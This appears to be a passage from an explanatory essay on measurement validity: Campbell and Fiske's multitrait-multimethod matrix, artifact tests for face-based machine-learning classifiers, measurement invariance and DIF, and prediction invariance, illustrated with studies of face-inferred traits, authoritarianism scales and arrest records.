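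Spanton and Guest also questioned whether the algorithm measured impressions well. Its scores for real faces correlated at only 0.22 with human ratings, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. All the artificial faces used in training were white. Most of the people whose judgments the algorithm imitated came from modern Western societies, and someone in the 16th century might have read the same faces differently.

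After readers complained about the terminology, Safra and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2022). They added "perceived" to the title and throughout the text, and stated that the algorithm does not measure anyone's actual trustworthiness. They also removed the abstract's claim that the trend paralleled a decline in violence and a rise in democratic values. They attributed the low correlation partly to the artificial faces, which had no hair or skin texture.

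The correction fixed the name of the score, but the corrected article still calls the results "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust". Safra and colleagues argue that people in more trusting societies care more about looking trustworthy, and that portraits record this wish. This argument does not assume that trustworthy-looking sitters were honest, so it is more defensible than physiognomy, but it adds another step that needs evidence.

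They tested this step with 2,277 selfies from six cities. People scored higher in places where surveys found more trust. But the comparison covers only six places, which could differ in many other ways, including how people usually pose.

A change in who sat for portraits could also explain the historical trend. In *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023) addressed this with 966 portraits of European sovereigns and their spouses, whose social position had stayed much the same. The scores again rose over time, so an increase in middle-class sitters cannot explain that result. But they found no change in 2,291 portraits from the Palace of Versailles, dated from 1483 to 1938. If the scores tracked a general rise in trust, they should probably have risen in these portraits too, unless trust changed differently in French society or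 among the people painted there.

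## Testing a score against other measures of the same trait

Safra and colleagues checked their selfie scores against surveys of trust. But two measures of a trait can agree just because they share a method. For instance, two scores that a computer derives from the same photograph can both be affected by its lighting and the sitter's expression. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to separate agreement about a trait from agreement due to a shared method. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations among all the measures.

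### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In Campbell and Fiske's account, every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. They set four conditions for a valid measure:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation is higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
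4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

The first condition concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

In an invented example, researchers study 1,000 men. One model scores each man's photograph for "offending", and another predicts how untrustworthy strangers would find his face. An interviewer who has not seen the photograph visits each man, rates how untrustworthy he looks, and has him privately report any offences on a tablet. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated measurements of the same trait by the same method.

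| Invented correlations | Photo: offending | Photo: appearance | Visit: offending | Visit: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: offending | (0.90) | | | |
| Photo: appearance | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Visit: offending | 0.10 | 0.08 | (0.60) | |
| Visit: appearance | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 | (0.70) |

The two measures of offending correlate at only 0.10. The photo-based offending score correlates much more strongly with the photo-based appearance score (0.75), and even with the interviewer's rating of appearance (0.35). It therefore tracks how untrustworthy a man looks more closely than it tracks the offences he reports. Strong correlations between different traits measured by one method, combined with weak correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, indicate a method artifact.

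The measures of appearance do better. Their correlation of 0.45 meets the first two conditions, although it fails the third because of the 0.75.

A better offending classifier would change only the three correlations that involve it. Suppose it correlated 0.50 with reported offences, 0.20 with the photo-based appearance score and 0.15 with the interviewer's rating. Both traits would then meet the first three conditions. Testing the fourth requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation per method, which is too few to form a pattern.

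Random error can make a good measure fail, because it weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

In the example, two measures of offending with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 could correlate at no more than √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.73, even if random error were their only flaw. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.10 by 0.73 to correct for this error raises it only to 0.14, so noise does not explain the poor agreement.

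Campbell and Fiske found strong method effects in much of the research they reviewed. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other, but ratings of each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The test was unreliable, but correcting for this raises these correlations to only 0.18 to 0.28. The children may have been rating how much they liked each classmate.

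Campbell and Fiske's original method has no significance tests, and it relies on correlations that measurement error distorts. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct for random error by estimating each combination of trait and method from several indicators, and then test the original method's conditions statistically.

### Three tests for machine-learning models

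Developers often have no second measure of the trait, but they can still test for artifacts they suspect.

In one test, the developer trains a baseline model on the suspected artifacts alone, such as file size, brightness and background, and compares its accuracy with the full model's. For a reward model, the artifact might be the length of an answer. Suppose the full model is 90% accurate, the baseline is 85% accurate and guessing is 50% accurate. The artifacts alone are then enough to reach most of the full model's accuracy. The other five percentage points could come from artifacts the developer did not think of, so they do not measure the trait's contribution.

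Another test uses data in which the source no longer matches the label, such as a set where half the photographs in each class come from the police and half from the web. Suppose a model responds only to the source and identifies it correctly for a share *q* of the photographs, whatever their label. If the source matches the label in a share *m* of the test photographs, then

accuracy = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *m*)

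With *q* = 0.95, accuracy is 95% when source and label always match, 86% when they match 90% of the time, and 50% when they match half the time. Bowyer and colleagues' test on FERET was a partial version of this, since FERET was a new source but presumably contained few criminals.

Developers can also change an artifact while keeping the trait fixed, for example by photographing the same person with and without a smile. If the score changes more than it does between two similar photographs, it depends on the smile.

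| Test | What failing shows | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact-only baseline | Artifacts could explain the accuracy, although the full model may use other cues | The artifacts tested, as the developer recorded them, cannot explain the accuracy |
| Uncoupled data | The model relied on the source, although retraining might reveal a real signal | The model uses something besides the source |
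| Changed artifact | The score depends on the artifact | The score does not depend on this artifact, but may depend on others |

A model can pass all three tests without measuring the trait. For example, a classifier that recognised "convictable" faces by the shape of the jaw would give a person about the same score in every photograph and would predict convictions wherever the photographs came from.

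### Personality scores from graduates' photographs

The "Photo Big 5" is a set of personality scores that a model infers from a photograph of a face. The scores are for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the five traits in the most widely used model of personality. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) calculated these scores from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 MBA graduates of 110 leading US business schools and compared the scores with the graduates' careers.

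The study has no records of what the graduates earned. A data company, Revelio Labs, estimated their pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The results therefore reflect the kinds of jobs people held, and can't show whether two people with the same job, employer and experience earned different amounts.

Guenzel and colleagues weighted the five scores by how well they predicted pay, then compared the 20% of graduates with the highest predicted pay to the 20% with the lowest. When they controlled only for graduation year, the pay gap was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. When they also controlled for race, age, business school, attractiveness and features of the photograph, the gap fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. By comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

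The researchers also say that the relationship is stronger than the one between attractiveness and pay, but they compare figures in different units. Their personality figures, 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women, are pay gaps between the top and bottom fifths, while their attractiveness figures are per standard deviation. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. For men, the attractiveness figure of 1.4% per standard deviation is therefore equivalent to a gap of about 3.9%, nearly as large as the gap for personality. For women, the equivalent gap for attractiveness is about 2.0%, still well below the gap for personality.

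#### Correlations with grades and test scores

Guenzel and colleagues obtained the grades of 1,374 students at several top schools and their scores on the GMAT, a business school admissions test. The photo scores' correlations with these measures averaged 0.06 in absolute value for men and 0.09 for women. This is discriminant evidence, since it suggests that the photo scores don't just measure academic ability. But scores that reflected only the quality of the photograph would probably also correlate weakly with grades. The schools had also selected students partly on grades and test scores, which narrowed the range of both and may have weakened the correlations.

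Low correlations with grades and test scores can also count against a measure of conscientiousness. Guenzel and colleagues cite survey research that links conscientiousness to better academic performance and test results. In their data, photo-based conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 with men's MBA grades and 0.07 with women's, and its correlation with the quantitative part of the GMAT was −0.16 for both sexes.

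#### Agreement with personality questionnaires

The graduates did not take personality tests, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The convergent evidence comes from *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* by Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), who developed the original model. They trained and tested it on 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers who completed a questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. Among the 1,245 volunteers set aside for testing, photo scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36. At the average correlation of 0.24, the model would correctly identify which of two random people scored higher on a trait 58% of the time.

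These correlations are a form of held-out accuracy, because the model learned from the same questionnaire. Ratings by people who knew the volunteers would have been a more independent measure, and Kachur and colleagues recommend using them in future.

The photo-based scores also do poorly on Campbell and Fiske's third condition. Among the female volunteers, photo-based conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated at −0.77, much more strongly than either score correlated with the questionnaire measure of the same trait (0.34 and 0.28). The questionnaire measures of the two traits also correlated, at −0.51, so the photographs did not create the whole relationship. Kachur and colleagues suggest that the stronger correlations between photo scores could have a biological basis, but could also come from differences in picture quality.

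The fourth condition clearly fails for men. The table compares correlations among Kachur and colleagues' volunteers with those among Guenzel and colleagues' graduates for five of the ten trait pairs.

| Pair of traits, men | Volunteers: questionnaire | Volunteers: photo | Graduates: photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
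| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.06 |

In the questionnaire data, more conscientious men also tend to be more agreeable, but male graduates with higher photo scores for conscientiousness tend to have lower ones for agreeableness. Business school graduates may differ from Russian volunteers, and Guenzel and colleagues used an updated model trained on data from 128,453 people, so either difference could explain some of the reversal. Because of the reversal, though, the original model's agreement with questionnaires is weak evidence about what the new scores measure in male graduates. The pattern for women was closer to the earlier one.

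#### Checks for artifacts

Guenzel and colleagues tested how facial expression affects the scores, using 297 laboratory photographs of 65 people who posed with both neutral and happy faces. For all five traits, the scores varied less than a third as much within individuals as between them. Smiling is therefore not the main source of the differences between people's scores, but the test doesn't cover clothing, make-up or camera quality.

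The researchers also compared two photographs of each of 273 graduates, one from LinkedIn and one from a business school directory, taken eight years apart on average. A one-point difference in the directory score went with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points in the LinkedIn score, which is good evidence of reliability. When they forced the fitted lines through zero, the slopes rose to between 0.93 and 0.96, but these figures mean little, because the scores cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and even two unrelated sets of such scores would give a slope of about 0.95.

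The study has no artifact-only baseline. The closest equivalent is a test that added attractiveness and features of the photograph, such as blurriness, glasses and expression, to a model of pay that already controlled for race and graduation year. The pay gap between the top and bottom fifths fell from 10.9% to 4.6% for men and from 11.5% to 8.6% for women. Some of this fall may reflect experience, since one of the added features was how old the person looked.

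Career success could also have influenced the photographs, since people who earn more can pay for better portraits. Men looked about 34 on average in their LinkedIn pictures but had finished their MBAs at about 30, so many of the pictures were probably taken after their first job. Photographs from the school directories would avoid this problem because they predate the graduates' later careers. The researchers had some of these but combined them with LinkedIn photographs when they analysed pay.

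#### Personality or the reaction to a face?

Guenzel and colleagues interpret the scores as measures of personality. They cite research suggesting that genes and hormones affect both faces and behaviour, and note that some of their results resemble those of personality surveys. For example, photo-based conscientiousness predicts attendance at a higher-ranked school, and extraversion predicts higher pay.

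Alternatively, employers and admissions staff may respond to how people look. Someone whose face seems conscientious might get a better job without being more conscientious than other applicants. Controlling for attractiveness does not rule this out, because a face can also look competent, trustworthy or outgoing.

In a newer version of the paper, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report that graduates tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when those traits match the job. This fits the personality explanation, but it would also happen if employers preferred salespeople who looked outgoing.

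If the scores measure personality rather than the impression a face makes, they should predict performance even when nobody assessing it has seen the person's face. The GMAT is the closest the study comes to such an outcome, and its negative correlation with conscientiousness does not support the personality explanation. But the test mainly measures academic skills, so it is a poor substitute for job performance. Researchers could test the two explanations better by giving the same graduates a personality questionnaire and asking strangers to rate their photographs. They could then check whether the photo scores still predicted pay among graduates with similar questionnaire results, and among graduates whose photographs received similar ratings.

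The evidence supports a weak relationship between something in the photographs and the jobs graduates get, but it does not establish that this something is the graduates' personality. Guenzel and colleagues say that their study does not endorse using such scores in hiring.

### Sexual orientation and blurred photographs

In 2018, Wang and Kosinski described a classifier that predicted sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises their study and one by Kachur and colleagues for treating a model's accuracy as evidence that facial structure and the predicted trait have a common cause.

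In a 2019 replication, John Leuner tested a rival explanation by training a model on heavily blurred photographs, which retain overall colour and brightness but little facial detail. These photographs provide something close to an artifact-only baseline. The model still predicted sexual orientation better than chance, so a classifier can do this without detailed information about facial structure. The result does not establish which cues Wang and Kosinski's classifier used, or that facial structure contains no information about sexual orientation.

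### When two measures share a bias

Agreement between two measures proves little if both have the same bias. Suppose each measure consists of the trait, a bias common to both, and its own random error:

score = *t* × trait + *b* × bias + error

If the scores, the trait and the bias all have a variance of 1, and the trait, the bias and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two measures is *t*² + *b*². With *t* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. It is the same if the two values are swapped, although in the first case the scores mostly measure the bias.

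A third measure without the bias can distinguish the two cases. If its *t* is 0.8, it will correlate 0.16 with each measure in the first pair and 0.64 with each measure in the second.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, which could create a false sense of security. A confidential survey of offending would be a more useful comparison, because its results do not depend on whom the police caught.

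AI systems may share biases as well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour, then had people and other language models rate samples of their writing. On "responsiveness", which covers how far a model adapts to and engages with users, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. A bias common to language models could explain the difference, but Contreras calls this explanation suggestive rather than established. With only 25 models, the data are also compatible with all three measures reflecting a single trait.

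## Testing whether a measure works the same way across groups

A measure that agrees well with others across a whole population may still work differently in the groups that make it up. On dating websites, for instance, a man and a woman of equal height tend to give different answers. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. It holds if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of indicator values, whatever group they belong to:

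P(*x*, given trait and group) = P(*x*, given trait)

Here *x* is the value of the indicator. Arrests fail the condition if police catch 20% of the offenders in one group and 40% of those in another. If one group offends more and the police treat everyone alike, the measure is still invariant even though that group has more arrests. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental tests, call a gap between groups "impact" if it comes from the trait and "bias" if it comes from the measurement.

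An indicator that fails invariance can still be useful. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine a psychologist who has no ruler and measures height with a questionnaire. One item is "I would do well on a basketball team". A fairly tall woman pictures a women's team and agrees, while a man of the same height pictures a men's team and disagrees. The item is biased as a measure of height in feet, but it works well as a measure of how tall people are for their sex. It can rank people of the same sex, but it can't compare a woman with a man. Paid annotators may also understand the same question differently. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

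### The factor model and four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance with a factor model, a measurement model that gives each indicator its own straight-line relation to the trait. For indicator *j* in group *g*,

indicator *j* = τ<sub>jg</sub> + λ<sub>jg</sub> × trait + error

The intercept τ is the expected value of the indicator for someone whose trait level is zero. The loading λ is how much that expected value rises when the trait rises by one unit. The researcher fits the model to both groups at once, first with few restrictions and then with more, and checks at each step whether the fit becomes significantly worse. *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) lists four levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones before it.

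| Level | What is equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect the trait | The general structure of the trait, but no numbers |
| Metric (weak) | The loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things |
| Scalar (strong) | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The error variances | Individual scores, for example against a cut-off |

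Suppose two groups both have an average trait level of 1. An indicator has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but its intercept is 2.0 in group A and 2.5 in group B. The average value of the indicator is then 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 in A and 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.3 in B. The gap of 0.5 is entirely an artifact of the different intercepts, because the groups have the same average trait level.

This indicator would pass a test of metric invariance because its loadings are equal across groups. Wicherts and Dolan (2010) warn in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* that many researchers believe equal loadings are enough, and so overlook bias that only a test of the intercepts would reveal.

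Equal intercepts and loadings do not guarantee that individuals are treated equally. Two people from different groups might each have an expected score one point below a cut-off. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first person's group and 1.0 in the second's, the first person has a 2% chance of passing and the second has a 16% chance. Meredith (1993) therefore argued in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* that fair hiring and admissions tests require strict invariance.

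Intercepts can differ even in tests that professionals design carefully. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined Black, Hispanic and white students who entered 176 US colleges between 2006 and 2008. They treated high-school grades and the three parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, as indicators of one underlying ability. The mathematics part failed the test of invariance in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and white students and in 29.9% of those between Hispanic and white students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students with the same underlying ability. Like every study of this kind, the study had to assume that at least one indicator worked the same way in both groups being compared.

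### Matching people and testing one item at a time

Educational testers developed a second approach, which looks for differential item functioning (DIF) in each question separately. Thissen's *Factorial Invariance and DIF* describes the two traditions as the same in substance but different in their research questions. Factorial invariance analysis tests one type of parameter at a time, such as all the loadings and then all the intercepts, while DIF analysis tests one item at a time. In 1979, Scheuneman defined an item as unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, regardless of group.

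The same method can test an institutional label. In an invented example, 700 people report their offences in a confidential survey, and a researcher looks up which of them were arrested.

| Offences reported | Group | Arrested | Not arrested | Share arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | A | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Few | B | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Many | A | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Many | B | 100 | 50 | 67% |

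Police arrested 27.5% of group A and 50% of group B. Part of this gap is impact, because half of group B reported many offences, compared with a quarter of group A. The Mantel-Haenszel method removes that part by comparing people only with others at the same level. Among those who reported few offences, the odds of arrest were 60/240 = 0.25 in A and 50/100 = 0.50 in B, a ratio of 2. The ratio is also 2 among those who reported many. The method combines the levels into a common odds ratio:

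common odds ratio = Σ(B arrested × A not arrested / *N*) / Σ(B not arrested × A arrested / *N*)

where *N* is the number of people at each level and Σ means a sum over the levels. In the example, this is (26.7 + 20) / (13.3 + 10) = 2. Without DIF it would be 1, apart from chance, and a chi-squared test shows whether the departure from 1 is larger than chance would explain.

An average over levels can hide differences that cancel out. If the odds ratio were 2 for people with few offences and 0.5 for people with many, the common ratio could come out close to 1. Logistic regression avoids this problem by adding a term for the interaction between group and level:

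log-odds of arrest = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × offences + β<sub>2</sub> × group + β<sub>3</sub> × offences × group

If β<sub>3</sub> is zero and β<sub>2</sub> is not, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level, and the DIF is called uniform. If β<sub>3</sub> is not zero, the difference depends on the level, and the DIF is called nonuniform. In the arrest example, β<sub>2</sub> is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and β<sub>3</sub> is zero.

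Both methods depend on the accuracy of the variable used to match people. If members of group B had left out more of their offences than members of group A, some people in the "few" rows would belong in the "many" rows, and the analysis would show DIF even if the police had treated both groups alike.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) explains that the best available measure of an ability is often the test that contains the question being checked. Testers therefore compare each question with the whole test. For example, in *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)*, El-Hamamsy, Zapata-Cáceres and colleagues (2023) applied invariance and DIF tests to the answers of 2,709 primary school pupils and concluded that their 25-question test was fair to boys and girls. Such results are good evidence that no single question favours one group more than the other questions do, but much weaker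 evidence about a bias shared by all 25.

### Anchor items

An anchor is an item that a researcher assumes to be free of DIF and uses to put both groups on the same scale. The choice of anchor can decide which items appear biased. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five yes/no items that have the same loading. Three work the same way in both groups, and the other two favour group B by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. The table shows what happens if the groups have equal trait levels and a researcher wrongly chooses item 5 as the anchor.

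| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | B's trait average minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The analysis now identifies the most biased item as fair and the three fair items as biased against group B, and it reports a nonexistent difference in the trait. Both rows of the table predict the same answers, so no amount of data could show which row is right.

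This makes the choice of anchors circular, because a researcher needs unbiased items to test the others for bias but has to find those items with the same kind of test. Some procedures start with a provisional set of anchors, drop the items that look biased, and repeat until the set stops changing. But Wallin and Huang point out that the final set may still contain biased items, because each round measures bias on a scale that the previous round's anchors defined.

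Another solution is to assume that most items are fair. The researcher then picks the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences, which sets the median difference to zero. In the example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method recovers the true differences. If the true differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the method would shift the median of 0.6 to zero and wrongly treat the three biased items as fair and the two fair items as biased.

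The data establish how items differ from each other. In both rows of the table, the figure for item 5 is 0.8 higher than for item 1, so at least one of the two items is unfair. Deciding which requires knowledge from outside the data, such as what each question means to the people who answer it.

### Authoritarianism among Black and white Americans

Political scientists commonly measure authoritarianism, a preference for conformity and obedience, by asking which qualities matter more in a child. In four questions, respondents choose between independence and respect for elders, curiosity and good manners, self-reliance and obedience, and being considerate and being well-behaved. Black Americans choose the "authoritarian" answers more often than white Americans, yet they tend to hold more egalitarian views on policy. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) investigated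 whether the measure works differently for the two groups. Someone might value respect for elders, for instance, because of family norms that have little to do with political authority.

Zheng used four surveys: the American National Election Studies (ANES) of 2008 and 2016, the 2008 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP) and a 2016 survey called Nationscape. In each, Zheng added four other questions as anchors. The answers fall into categories, so thresholds replace intercepts. A threshold is the level at which a person switches from one answer to the next. The table gives *p*-values, the probability of a misfit at least as large if the parameters were equal. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence that they differ.

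| Survey | Subject of the anchor questions | Anchors only: equal thresholds | All items: equal loadings | All items: equal thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANES 2008 | Complex thinking, whether people can change | 0.001 | 0.714 | 0.001 |
| CCAP 2008 | Relaxing, friends, keeping busy, not getting upset | below 0.001 | 0.158 | below 0.001 |
| ANES 2016 | Strong opinions, personality | 0.250 | 0.426 | 0.001 |
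| Nationscape 2016 | Feelings about Latino, Asian and Jewish people and the alt-right | below 0.001 | 0.096 | below 0.001 |

In all four surveys, the loadings passed and the thresholds failed. Zheng concludes that the questions are related to authoritarianism in the same way in both groups, but that Black and white respondents with the same level of it choose different answers. In most of the surveys, Black respondents gave authoritarian answers at lower levels of authoritarianism than white respondents did. In the CCAP, they did so at higher levels on three of the four questions.

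When Zheng let some thresholds differ between the groups, the estimated gap in authoritarianism shrank but did not disappear, except in the CCAP, which again departed from the pattern. The adjusted scores were also more strongly related than the ordinary scale to views on subjects such as immigration and terrorism.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the anchors, which are weak. In three of the surveys, the anchors failed their own test of equal thresholds, so the full set of items could have failed there partly because of the anchors rather than the child-rearing questions. The clearest evidence against the child-rearing questions comes from the 2016 ANES, where the anchors passed but the full set failed.

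Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings. But if an anchor's intercept is higher in one group and the researcher assumes it is equal, the intercept difference appears in the factor model as a false difference in the trait. The paper itself says elsewhere that at least one indicator needs both an equal loading and an equal threshold. It is also inconsistent about which items the model held equal. The main text says they were the anchors, but an appendix describes constraining the other items and letting the anchors vary.

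Zheng also chose anchors that are conceptually unrelated to authoritarianism, so they provide little information about it. In the CCAP, their loadings for white respondents ranged only from −0.06 to 0.04. If the groups differed by one unit of authoritarianism, an anchor with a loading of 0.04 would differ between them by only 0.04, so a bias of 0.04 in the anchor would look the same as a one-unit difference in authoritarianism. Nationscape has the opposite problem, because feelings about Latino, Asian and Jewish people had loadings of −0.67 to −0.82, stronger than those of the child-rearing questions (0.51 to 0.61). The trait in that model may therefore be largely an attitude toward minorities.

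In Zheng's simulations, the method came close to the true gap of 0.2, but the anchors there were designed to be unbiased. The real surveys give good reason to distrust the ordinary comparison of Black and white scores, but they do not provide a trustworthy corrected figure.

### A bias that every indicator shares

Even with many indicators and no obvious misfit, a test of invariance has a blind spot. Suppose that bias shifts every indicator in proportion to its loading, so that

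τ<sub>jg</sub> = τ<sub>j</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub> × δ<sub>g</sub>

where δ<sub>g</sub> is the amount of bias in group *g*. If the average trait level in the group is μ<sub>g</sub>, the average of indicator *j* is

τ<sub>j</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub> × δ<sub>g</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub> × μ<sub>g</sub> = τ<sub>j</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub> × (δ<sub>g</sub> + μ<sub>g</sub>)

The bias and the trait average appear only as the sum δ<sub>g</sub> + μ<sub>g</sub>. A model with no bias and a trait average equal to that sum fits the data equally well, so the indicators pass the test of scalar invariance. Wallin and Huang derive this as a general property of such models. The wrong anchor in their example causes the same kind of error by moving a constant amount from the items to the trait.

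Arrests, charges and convictions could easily follow this pattern. Suppose that each additional unit of offending adds an average of 1 arrest, 0.6 charges and 0.4 convictions to a person's record, and that group B averages 0.5 more arrests, 0.3 more charges and 0.2 more convictions than group A. At least three explanations fit these gaps exactly.

| Explanation | B's offending minus A's | Extra policing of B | Gap in arrests | Gap in charges | Gap in convictions |
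|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B offends more | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Police arrest B more readily | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B offends less but faces much heavier policing | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The proportions match because charges and convictions begin with an arrest. If prosecutors and courts treat both groups alike, extra arrests lead to charges and convictions at the same rate, whether they came from more offending or more patrols.

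The bias can also be a higher detection rate. If police catch twice as large a share of the offences in group B, all three loadings double in that group. The model can also fit this pattern with equal loadings across groups, if trait levels in B are estimated to be twice as large and twice as spread out.

The test can still detect a bias that enters at one stage. If juries convicted members of group B more readily, the gap in convictions might be 0.35 instead of 0.2, and the three indicators would no longer fit one trait difference. Arrests of innocent people could also break the pattern if prosecutors drop those cases more often than others. But records that pass the test may all share one policing bias, so passing shows that they measure the same thing in both groups, which may not be offending.

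### Why one label cannot be tested

A single indicator can't show whether a measure works the same way in two groups. *J* indicators in two groups give 2*J* averages. If the loadings are known, a scalar model explains these averages with *J* + 1 numbers: *J* shared intercepts and one difference in the trait. The data can therefore contradict the model in *J* − 1 ways, which is two for three indicators and zero for one. If conviction is the only indicator, and courts convict 2% of group A and 4% of group B, the model can always explain the gap exactly as a difference in criminality.

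A classifier trained on convictions alone is in this position. Its score is not a second indicator, because the model learned to predict convictions and will tend to reproduce whatever bias they contain. Adding arrests would not help much, because they share the bias described above, so the developer needs an indicator that does not depend on the police.

Self-reported offending is one measure that could help distinguish between two explanations that fit the official records equally well. Suppose that one more unit of offending adds 0.8 to a self-report score. If group B really offended more by 0.5 units, its members should score 0.4 higher on average. If the gap in arrests came only from policing, the groups should have equal average scores.

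Self-reports also contain errors. People forget offences, conceal them or sometimes exaggerate them. Concealment is most damaging when one group conceals more than another, for example because its members have more reason to fear that the police will see their answers. Surveys also tend to miss people who are in prison, have no fixed address or refuse to take part, and these people may have offended more than those who answer.

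Surveys of victims do not require offenders to incriminate themselves, but they cannot cover murder or offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession. A burglary victim may never see the burglar, and a robbery victim may misjudge the robber's age or race. Victim surveys also describe offending by groups without identifying individual offenders. A developer can use them to check whether a gap in arrests roughly matches a gap in offending, but not to correct the label on a particular person's photograph.

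A disagreement between two sources therefore shows that they do not work alike across groups, but not which one is biased, as with a pair of test items. If group B scored only 0.1 higher on self-reports instead of 0.4, the police might be arresting its members too readily, or its members might be hiding more of their offences.

### Equal measurement and equal prediction

Without independent indicators, many auditors instead check whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group, a property called prediction invariance. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that prediction invariance generally conflicts with measurement invariance when groups differ in their average level of the trait.

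The conflict comes from random error. Suppose that a score equals the trait plus error in both groups, so that measurement is invariant, and that the outcome also equals the trait plus some unrelated error. Let *r* be the reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the trait. With normal distributions and the same *r* in both groups,

expected outcome, given score and group = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × μ<sub>g</sub>

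The formula includes the second term because a score is partly luck, so the best forecast lies between the score and the person's group average. Let *r* be 0.8, and let the trait average be 0 in group A and 1 in group B. For someone who scores 0.5, the expected outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 in group A and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 in group B. The same score therefore predicts different outcomes in the two groups, even though it measures the trait the same way in both.

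To make the predictions equal, the scores of group B would have to be too high by a fixed amount *b*. The expected outcome in B would then be

1 + 0.8 × (score − 1 − *b*) = 0.8 × score + 0.2 − 0.8 × *b*

This equals the formula for group A, 0.8 × score, when *b* is 0.25. So if a score predicts equally well for both groups, members of B score 0.25 points higher than members of A with the same trait level.

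The conflict disappears if the groups have the same trait average or if the score contains no random error. The two properties can also fail together, as they would in the example with a bias of 0.1, so unequal predictions don't prove that the measurement is sound. Culpepper and colleagues describe the relation more strictly than this, as if one property must hold whenever the other fails.

In their own data, they looked for cases in which students from different groups who had the same scores later earned different college grades. When they corrected for random error in the scores, nearly a quarter of the significant differences were no longer significant.

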